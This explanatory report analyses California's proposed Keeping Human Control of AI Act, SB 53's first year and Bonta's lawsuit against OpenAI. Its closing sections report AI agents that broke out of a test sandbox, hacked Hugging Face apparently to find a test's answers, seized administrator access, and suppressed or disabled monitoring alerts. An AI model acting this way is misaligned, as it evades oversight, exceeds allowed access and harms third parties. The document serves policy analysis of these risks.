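# California Senator Josh Becker's frontier AI safety bill (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act)

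## What was proposed, by whom and when

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act is a California State Senate bill that would require the largest AI developers to publish monthly accounts of how they use their computing power. It would also let a state agency limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park in Silicon Valley, introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of the Legislature's 2027-28 session.

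The new Legislature has not yet considered the bill, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, an AI-assisted digest from Data Governance Signal that cites Becker's press release. The bill would give the new powers to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (CalOES), which already receives companies' reports of AI safety incidents.

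### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The frontier model of one year is an ordinary model a year or two later, and lawmakers usually define the term with a numerical threshold. California's existing AI transparency law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025 (SB 53), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and its drafters raised it in response to objections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

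Becker said at the Capitol that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), which added that the five "were not specified". Data Governance Signal instead uses SB 53's phrase, "large frontier developers", to describe who would be covered. That phrase includes any developer whose revenue crosses a threshold, while applying Becker's description would require a measure of speed and someone to apply it.

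Computing power means the processing capacity of AI chips. A developer has a limited amount at any moment, so how it divides that capacity between jobs gives some indication of its priorities. According to Data Governance Signal, the monthly reports would divide computing power into three categories. Research and development covers training new models and the experiments that lead up to it. Serving customers means running finished models each time somebody uses them. Risk mitigation is the bill's term for work that makes models safer, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Some work fits two categories, such as training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. The reported split will therefore depend heavily on how the bill defines each category.

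Becker's bill would regulate internal deployment by making companies wait before they use a new model to train others. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release. Engineers may have a new model write code and run experiments for weeks or months while outsiders do not know that it exists. A safety rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would not cover that period.

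That waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A model takes over part of the research for its successor, which then arrives sooner or turns out better, and can take over a larger part of the research for the next model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the safety research firm Guidelight AI Standards, said this cycle speeds up both the technology and its dangers, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

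Definitions of the term vary, and the choice of definition affects what a law would cover. That article describes AI that improves itself "without human intervention". Under that definition, a company could fall outside the rule by keeping a few engineers involved. The outlet's report from the day before describes AI systems that build more capable successors, a broader definition that sets no condition about human involvement. The powers described in both articles fit the broader definition better, because they include limits on using AI to automate AI research whether or not people still supervise it.

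### The author and the sponsors

Becker is the bill's author, and its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode (also called Encode AI) and the Secure AI Project. In California, the author is the legislator who carries a bill, and a sponsor is an official or group that backs it and often helps to draft it. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, so headlines such as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* are slightly imprecise.

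Senator Josh Becker represents California's 13th Senate district. A December 2025 press release from his office, *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order*, identifies him as chair of the Senate's Select Committee on Economic Development and Technological Innovation and attacks a federal order against state AI laws as a threat to lives. Two of his earlier AI bills were on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk at the end of the 2024 session, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Bills authored by Becker await Newsom approval*. Another, SB 1142, dealt with deepfakes and impersonation, according to his office's *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians*. That bill concerned what people do with AI and how large platforms handle the results, while the new one concerns how a developer uses its own chips before it has a product.

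Becker argues for acting at the state level partly because California has leverage. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the state has "the heft with our economy" and is home to many AI companies, and he argued that other states tend to follow California's lead. At the Capitol on 7 December, he said, "We need to make sure humans control AI and not AI controlling humans."

Attorney General Bonta is the only sponsor who runs a law enforcement office, and that office already has AI cases open. His staff monitor compliance with SB 53 and are investigating Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of models during testing, and he supports Becker's bill as a way to deal with the problems underlying that suit. He told reporters that he was "not holding [his] breath" for a federal law that would do the same job, according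 to Focal News.

The two advocacy groups also co-sponsored SB 53, along with a third group; Encode AI (2025) listed the co-sponsors as itself, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Action California. Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, called Becker's bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. Kessler's group is a sponsor, so this is advocacy, but the bill's reported powers do go well beyond the publishing and reporting duties that make up most of SB 53.

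### From the autumn proposals to 7 December

Becker's office calls the bill "AI pacing legislation". In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, three state legislators called for a voluntary pact on pacing. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification of compliance. Becker's bill would put pacing and outside verification into law.

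At the end of that month, a separate, blunter bill with a similar name appeared in Washington. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported on Congressman Ro Khanna's plan for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

In October Becker proposed that major AI developers devote a set share of their research to safety, publish what they invest in it and have the figures independently verified. This can only have been an announcement, because the Legislature had finished its work for the 2025-26 session and legislators were describing new bills as future plans. At a hearing on 27 October about the results of SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session" (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards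 and regulations*).

The December bill could plausibly be the October proposal written out in full, but nothing on record confirms this, and neither Focal News nor Data Governance Signal connects the two in its coverage of the bill's introduction. Both have the same author, and both involve setting aside money or computing power for safety, publishing figures, and having someone outside the company check them. However, the October proposal called for a set share of research, while the December bill, as Data Governance Signal describes it, lets CalOES require a minimum share of computing power after making certain findings, so the share could be zero until the agency acts.

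In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up AI safety recommendations, and on 18 November he released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign that wants an immediate cap on automated AI research, the report recommends giving the state standby authority to impose a cap once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign quotes this line from the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Becker's bill includes a similar standby power, so by December the governor's office, the senator and the attorney general all supported the idea of limiting automated AI research.

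Newsom also considered calling a special session to bring lawmakers back to take up AI safety before he left office in January. He was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to sign on first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (26 November 2026). Becker's bill went into the regular session instead.

Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December, the day the session opened. *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, a web page with a video from his office, is dated 4 December, but a senator cannot introduce a bill before the session opens, so the page is best read as an announcement.

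Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, also introduced AI bills that Monday. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and another would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The moratorium matches McNerney's bill, not Becker's. Both senators want to slow recursive self-improvement, but McNerney would stop it for a time, while Becker would have an agency monitor the figures and raise or lower the pace, which CBS News calls "speed limits".

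### How it could become law

Becker's bill must first go through one or more Senate committees and then a vote of the full Senate. If it passes, the Assembly repeats the process, and the Senate must agree to any changes the Assembly makes. The governor can then sign or veto the bill. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, though this almost never happens. A new bill must wait about 30 days before a committee can hear it, unless three quarters of the house vote to skip the wait, so little could happen to Becker's bill before January.

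SB 53 is a good guide to how long the legislative process takes, because it dealt with the same companies and had two of the same sponsors. Its dates come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as first filed, a later bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and announcements by Encode AI and by Governor Newsom's office (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

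| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 13-0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it, 6-0 |
| 28 May | The Senate passes it, 37-0, with Becker in favour |
| 9 July | Wiener announces amendments that expand it |
| 12 September | The Assembly passes it, 45-7 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

The unanimous Senate vote in May is a less promising sign for AI bills than it seems, because the senators, including Becker, were voting on a smaller bill. Wiener announced the industry-wide transparency provisions six weeks later, and opposition emerged in the Assembly once it was considering the larger bill.

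Legislators narrowed SB 53 in 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly's committee analysis. The changes included raising the revenue threshold, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removing a power for the attorney general to issue certain regulations. Becker's bill would bring back outside verification and give an agency discretion to set limits, a broader power than the one removed in 2025. Its sponsors are in effect seeking more than they gave up then, at a time when concern about AI is much higher.

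If Becker's bill moved as fast as SB 53, it would reach the governor in September 2027. It could take longer, because the session lasts two years and a bill that clears the Senate by the end of January 2028 can remain under consideration through that summer.

Newsom will have left office by then, so the decision on Becker's bill would fall to his successor. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, is next in line. Newsom had until 12 October 2025 to decide on SB 53, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, and signed it two weeks before the deadline. At the start of December he was planning an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026), but such an order can only prepare for laws that someone else signs. Becerra's view is largely unknown. In mid-September,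 during the campaign, neither he nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements that Newsom had called for the same day, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

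## What the bill would require

Becker's bill would make developers report each month how they divide their computing power, and it would let CalOES change that division. Data Governance Signal's summary of Becker's press release and two Focal News articles, all from 7 and 8 December, describe the terms. The three accounts agree on the outline but differ on points that matter to the companies, such as whether a cap applies from the start.

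KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a different name for the bill, the "Frontier AI Safety Act," and describes only a duty to disclose how much computing power goes to safety research. This is almost certainly the same bill, since the station credits it to Becker and quotes the same remark about humans controlling AI.

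### Which companies it covers

Becker's mention of the five labs moving fastest was probably a count of the companies the bill would cover, not the legal test for coverage. If five companies currently meet SB 53's definition of a "large frontier developer", the term used in Data Governance Signal's summary, then his remark and the summary describe the same group. Under a test based on speed, a company could drop out of the top five by saying less about its progress.

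Thresholds based on training computation and revenue are easier to apply, but they go out of date. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can stay below the 10^26-operation threshold with a model as capable as those above it. SB 53 partly addresses this. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Department of Technology advises lawmakers on how to refine the law's scope as the technology changes.

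SB 53's revenue test suits Becker's bill less well than it suits SB 53. A well-funded start-up could pursue recursive self-improvement by keeping its models in-house and using them only to build better models. With no revenue, it would fall outside the definition. To cover such a developer, Becker's bill would need a different test, perhaps based on how much computing power a company controls.

### What the monthly reports would show

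Developers would have to publish the reports, so rivals, investors and journalists, as well as the state, would see the figures. Most of the information CalOES now gets about these companies' internal operations is secret. Under SB 53, large developers confidentially send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests, according to the summary on CalMatters' bill-tracking site.

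The accounts differ on how the reports would divide up computing power. Data Governance Signal lists risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Focal News describes a comparison between safety work and work that advances capabilities, but doesn't mention customers. If a developer used 5% of its computing power for risk mitigation, 50% for research and development and 45% for serving customers, its safety share would be 5% of the total, or about 9% with customer use excluded. Readers could calculate both figures from a three-part report, but a two-part report would show only the higher, more flattering one.

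It is also unclear whether each report would cover the whole company. Focal News describes reports on developers' "most advanced models", which could mean a separate report for each model. That would leave out a good deal of safety research. Becker told reporters that AI should be "interpretable", meaning that people can work out how a model arrives at its answers, but researchers do much of their interpretability work on small models because they are cheaper to study.

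The hardest category to define may be the computing power a developer uses to run finished models for its own staff. When an engineer has a model write and test training code, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer asks for code, but the result is used to build the next model. Given the bill's purpose, this should count as research and development. If developers could report it together with customer use, the reports would miss much of the activity the bill is meant to slow.

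### Who would check the reports, and who would pay

Independent evaluators would verify the reports, but none of the three accounts names them or explains how they would qualify. They may come from SB 813, which Newsom signed in September. That law sets up a framework for independent outside assessments of AI safety risks, according to the California Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026). One of McNerney's new bills would use evaluators established under an earlier law, but no account says that Becker's would.

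It is also unclear how much checking the bill would require. Data Governance Signal calls the reports "subject to independent verification", which could mean a full check of every report or only a right to inspect some of them. Fully checking every report from five companies would mean sixty checks a year. Each check would depend on good internal records of which jobs ran on which chips. Companies that now keep such records for their own planning would have to keep them in a form an outsider can test.

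Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being determined, according to Focal News. That leaves open both the amount and who would pay it. If developers hire and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to please them. If the state pays, the evaluations may have to wait for money in the budget, as SB 53's planned public computing cluster did. The state could avoid both problems by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluators itself, but this would give opponents a new fee to object to.

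Lawmakers would also have to decide how soon the checks begin. An audit requirement that was dropped from SB 53 would have taken effect after a delay, but the accounts of Becker's bill mention no such delay.

### What CalOES could order

The bill would give CalOES up to four powers over how developers build and use frontier models. The three accounts describe these powers differently, and some of the differences affect how much of a company's work the powers would cover.

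| Power | Focal News, 7 December | Data Governance Signal, 7 December | Focal News, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit computing power for development | Cap on the share used for recursive self-improvement | Limits on computing power used to build more capable systems | Limits on frontier model research and development |
| Limit the automation of AI research | Covered by the same cap | Limits on internal deployment of models that automate AI research | A separate restriction on using AI to automate AI research |
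| Require a minimum share for risk mitigation | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Delay internal deployment | A wait before new models help to train others | A delay for models that automate AI research | A delay for new frontier models generally |

The limit on computing power could cover all frontier research and development, including training runs that people design and manage themselves, or only recursive self-improvement. The narrower limit would require a figure for how much of the research AI systems did, which the three-part monthly report does not contain. Either the reports would have to be more detailed than the accounts suggest, or the limit would cover research and development as a whole. The broader limit fits the reporting categories better and is closer to what the two later-listed accounts in the table describe.

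A separate power over automated research would matter most for models already in use, because a delay to internal deployment affects only new models. If a company's existing model were running experiments around the clock, CalOES would need a way to restrict what it does, for example by limiting how many experiments it can start without a person's approval.

The scope of the delay would also need to be defined. In the narrowest version, staff could immediately use a new model for anything except training other models. "Training" would need a careful definition, because a model can help train another by writing example answers for it to learn from, grading its answers, or writing the software that runs the training. In the broadest version, staff could not use a new frontier model at all until the delay ended.

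Even the broadest delay would have to exempt safety testing, since testing a model means running it inside the company. Bonta alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI's experimental models escaped its control during testing. A delay with that exemption would not have prevented such an escape, though better security around the tests might have.

Of the four powers, only the minimum share for risk mitigation would make a developer do more of something. It would also slow development, because chips assigned to risk mitigation cannot be used to build the next model.

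### Does the bill itself set a cap?

The bill probably does not itself set a cap on computing power for recursive self-improvement, but leaves CalOES to decide whether to impose one and how high to set it. The first Focal News article, however, suggests that limits would apply from the start. It says that companies "would face a cap" on this computing power and would have to wait before using new models to train others, and that CalOES would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

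Focal News' article the next day lists all four powers as things CalOES "could" do once certain findings have been made. Data Governance Signal says that the bill would cap computing power used to build more capable systems, but it also lists limits on computing power among the steps that CalOES could take, each of which would require findings.

The best evidence for the second version is that none of the accounts gives a number for the cap. A cap written into the law would need a number, or at least a formula, and reporters are unlikely to have left it out. The quarterly adjustments also fit this version, in which CalOES would set a limit after making its findings and then revisit it.

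A third possible reading is that the bill orders CalOES to set a cap by a certain date and leaves only the number to the agency. Developers would then know that a limit was coming, rather than only that one might. Two of the three accounts use the word "could", which counts against this reading but does not rule it out.

### What CalOES would have to show first

The bill would let CalOES step in when AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems, according to Focal News. The word "could" sets a fairly low bar, because the agency would not have to show that harm had occurred or was likely. The test also seems to apply to the pace of AI in general. If so, a careful developer might face limits because a rival was moving too fast. Limiting only the rival would be fairer to the careful developer, but other companies could then race ahead.

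The article says "lawmakers" would make the necessary findings, which is probably a mistake. Data Governance Signal calls them "regulatory findings", and those normally come from an agency. Relying on a vote by the Legislature would also be a slow way to handle an emergency. The Legislature is out of session for part of every year, so the power could go unused for months while models improved.

The monthly reports would give CalOES only some of the evidence it would need for its findings. They would show how much computing power a developer puts into research, but not how quickly its models are improving. A company can make a large advance with modest computing power if it finds a better method, or use a great deal on a training run that fails. The agency would also have the incident reports and confidential risk summaries it receives under SB 53. It might still need its own tests of new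 models, or staff who can judge other people's tests, and no account of the bill mentions money for either.

Before issuing an order, CalOES would have to consider less burdensome options. Focal News describes this as working with the private sector on alternatives to intervention. For example, a developer might agree to have engineers approve each large experiment that a model proposes. This step could produce quick agreements without a dispute, but a developer could also use it to stall, by offering one alternative after another while its models kept working. A deadline for the review would limit such delays, but none of the accounts mentions one.

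California's ordinary rulemaking process could also make quarterly adjustment difficult. An agency that proposes a regulation must normally give the public at least 45 days to comment, and a separate state office then reviews it. These steps would take up most of a quarter before a new limit could take effect. The bill could let CalOES use the state's faster emergency procedure or issue orders to individual companies. Faster procedures leave companies less time to point out mistakes, so opponents are likely to scrutinize this part of the text.

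### What changed between October and December

October's proposal would have required the safety share, but under the bill CalOES could choose whether to require it. Data Governance Signal and the second Focal News article both list this among the agency's powers, and no account describes a share that would apply automatically.

The December version also changes the base from research to all computing power, including the chips that serve customers. If a developer uses half its computing power for research of all kinds, 10% of that half is 5% of the total, so the same percentage would require twice as much under the December version. That version would also leave out most of what a company spends on safety researchers' salaries, which an October-style count of research investment could have included.

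The December version of the bill keeps the outside verification that Becker announced in October and requires monthly publication. It also adds limits on research, automation and internal deployment. The bill is now weaker in one respect and much stronger in others. The October proposal would have required every major developer to do a fixed amount of safety work but let it build new models as fast as it liked, whereas the December version would let the state slow model development.

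### A developer's first months under the bill

Tamarack is a hypothetical company that runs 500,000 AI chips and meets the bill's definition of a covered developer. In this example, Becker's bill passes in 2027 and takes effect on 1 January 2028, the usual date for a California law signed the autumn before. All the figures that follow are invented, including the limits that CalOES sets.

In February Tamarack prepares its report for January, when its chips could run for 372 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The company classifies 5% of them as risk mitigation, 55% as research and development and 40% as serving customers. An independent evaluator checks these figures against the company's records and finds that 11 million of the risk mitigation chip-hours went to training a model to follow instructions more reliably. Tamarack considers this safety work, but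 the evaluator considers it product development and moves it out of risk mitigation, which cuts that category's share from 5% to 2%.

Tamarack finishes a new model at the start of February and has it run experiments for the next one. Over the following weeks the balance shifts towards research.

| Share of Tamarack's computing power | January | February | March | Under a CalOES order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
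| Research and development | 58% | 62% | 68% | At most 60% |
| Serving customers | 40% | 36% | 30% | Company's choice |
| Risk mitigation | 2% | 2% | 2% | At least 10% |

CalOES has the full quarter's figures in April, more than two months after the new model started doing research. The rising research share could mean that AI is taking over the work, or that Tamarack has begun a large training run. The agency reads in the company's confidential risk summary that the model now designs most experiments and that engineers review only a sample of them. CalOES concludes that this could threaten the company's ability to control its systems.

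CalOES then considers less burdensome options. Tamarack offers to have engineers approve every experiment above a certain size. CalOES could accept that offer and require nothing more. Suppose instead that it finds the offer too weak and orders the limits in the table, along with a 60-day wait before staff can use the company's next model. Tamarack then has to move 8% of its computing power, or 40,000 chips, from research to risk mitigation. The wait doesn't affect the model already in use, so CalOES also limits how many experiments that model can start by itself.

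By summer Tamarack has bought another 100,000 chips. Its 60% research allowance now comes to 360,000 chips, more than the 340,000 it was using in March, before the order, so the company is doing more research while obeying the cap. To hold research at its March level, CalOES would have to lower the cap to about 57% at the next quarterly review, and keep lowering it as the company grew. A limit on the total amount of computing power would avoid this, but the first Focal News article describes a cap on a share. This choice would greatly affect how much the bill slows a fast-growing company.

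### Penalties

None of the accounts mentions a penalty for filing a false report, missing a deadline or breaking a CalOES limit. The attorney general's office enforces SB 53 and is the obvious candidate to enforce this bill too, since Bonta is sponsoring it. The size of the penalty matters more here than in a disclosure law. Publishing a report is a relatively small burden, so even a modest fine gives a developer a reason to comply. But obeying a limit on research could set it back months against its rivals, and it might choose to pay a fixed fine instead. A penalty that grew with each day of a violation, or a court order to stop, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

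## SB 53's first year and the lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, and Becker's bill would build on it. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked another company. State officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older laws that are not specific to AI.

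### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires the largest developers to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them, but it sets no safety standard itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the final version of the bill.

The main document is the "frontier AI framework", in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company must explain when it would treat a model's abilities as dangerous, what safeguards it would then apply, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every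 year and publish any major change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

A weak framework can comply with the law. Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that uses no outside assessors can just say so. But breaking a promise made in the framework is a violation, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible.

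Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Those below the $500 million revenue threshold need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The report is due when a company deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report.

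SB 53 relies on confidential risk summaries to oversee large developers' internal use of their own models. Developers must send these summaries to CalOES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators removed that requirement.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it.

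SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who used it. Other employees, such as an engineer on an unrelated team who notices an agent misbehaving, must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection before the bill passed.

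The maximum fine is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

### Catastrophic risks and incident reports

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

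- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law counts each incident separately, so smaller harms never add up to a catastrophe. Eighty incidents that each caused $20 million in damage would cost $1.6 billion in total, but none would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

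A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to CalOES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law, as the Legislature passed it, also lets the public report incidents to CalOES. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

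Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. A loss of control, for example, is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. The term usually means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's direction and people cannot readily stop it. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators limited some categories to incidents with actual harm.

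### The record since January 2026

The biggest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes this on its site as an established voluntary practice, but adds that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. For the leading companies, SB 53 mainly changed the legal status of documents they would probably have published anyway. These companies can no longer quietly drop a commitment, and the state can fine them for breaking one.

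The public does not yet know how many incident reports CalOES has received. The agency's first annual report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027, and it will contain only anonymous, combined information. Because the law covers so few companies, CalOES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers by the same date. Both should be available when legislators begin hearings on Becker's bill, though neither is likely to show how a particular company behaved.

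Before SB 53 took effect, critics warned that the state would struggle to tell whether companies were complying. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to check, and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case largely fits that prediction. OpenAI says it learned of the breach from the victim. Bonta's office then had to use subpoenas to find out more.

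*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, assesses SB 53 more favourably. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma over evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices in the meantime, and the information they disclose should help lawmakers write better rules later. By that standard, the law can be useful in its first year without preventing accidents, provided it brings the important ones to the state's attention.

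Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research. Becker's bill addresses recursive self-improvement directly and would help with evaluation through independent verification. It does much less to provide information about serious incidents, the gap that the OpenAI breach exposed.

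Ten months after SB 53 took effect, basic questions about how to apply it were still open, including how detailed a framework should be and how CalOES should sort the incident information it receives. Michael Chen, one of the report's co-authors, now works at CalOES, which gives the state some relevant expertise. Another co-author now works at Anthropic, one of the companies the law is meant to cover, so the regulator and the companies are hiring from the same small group of specialists.

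The Assembly took up SB 53's results at its hearing on 27 October. Members of the privacy committee questioned company executives and outside experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents, Leathley reported. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it wasn't acceptable to let companies put models "into the wild" and then live with the consequences. Her objection was to how companies release models, but OpenAI was still testing the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

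Lawmakers also asked the companies to help write new rules. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told Newsom in a letter that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. This would be a much stronger remedy than SB 53's fines, and courts could use it against Anthropic's own models.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses a model and other software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet.

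OpenAI has acknowledged the central facts. On 21 July it announced that its AI had escaped the sandbox and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On 26 August it reported that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

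OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications that its customers use.

Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test. If so, they attacked a real company to cheat on a test rather than to do damage. OpenAI's controls had already failed by then, and the harm was limited partly because of what the agents happened to be looking for.

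The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the lawsuit, describes the attack as lasting about two and a half days and involving hundreds of agents working together. Xinhua reports the complaint's figure as about 700. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

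Bonta also alleges that OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks by the company's agents on databases of code that many applications use, public information websites, and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The total is hard to interpret without more detail, because one incident might be an agent briefly opening a website it should not have been able to reach, and another might be an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

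### Why the breach fell outside SB 53

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Comparing the breach with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident shows why.

| Kind of incident | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
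| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion | Five datasets accessed |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such deception | Arguable |

The deception category comes closest to applying because it does not require anyone to get hurt. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a security flaw is not necessarily deception. It is also unclear whether the exception for tests applies. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and asking a model to hack a practice target is not obviously the same as asking it to deceive the company running the test.

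A later disclosure may fit this category better. According to Boone's summary of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because the agents were in use inside the company, the exception for tests might not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

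Legislators knew they were narrowing these categories in 2025. Requiring harm made sense if the aim was to spare companies from reporting every odd test result, but it also meant that CalOES would hear about many failures only after somebody got hurt, which is too late for a warning system. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stronger bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identifies this requirement as one of the provisions missing from SB 53. The ability to shut a model down would have helped in July only after somebody at OpenAI knew that a shutdown was needed.

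The confidential risk summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports because they describe the company's assessment of a risk. OpenAI's summaries may have discussed the danger of models escaping from tests, but SB 53 does not require a summary to list each time something went wrong.

### Bonta's case

Two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and hacking on 10 August, before Bonta's investigation became public. Their background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described a race between people who find security flaws to fix them and people who find them to attack. The Hugging Face breach didn't clearly fit either group, because the attack came from a developer's own test.

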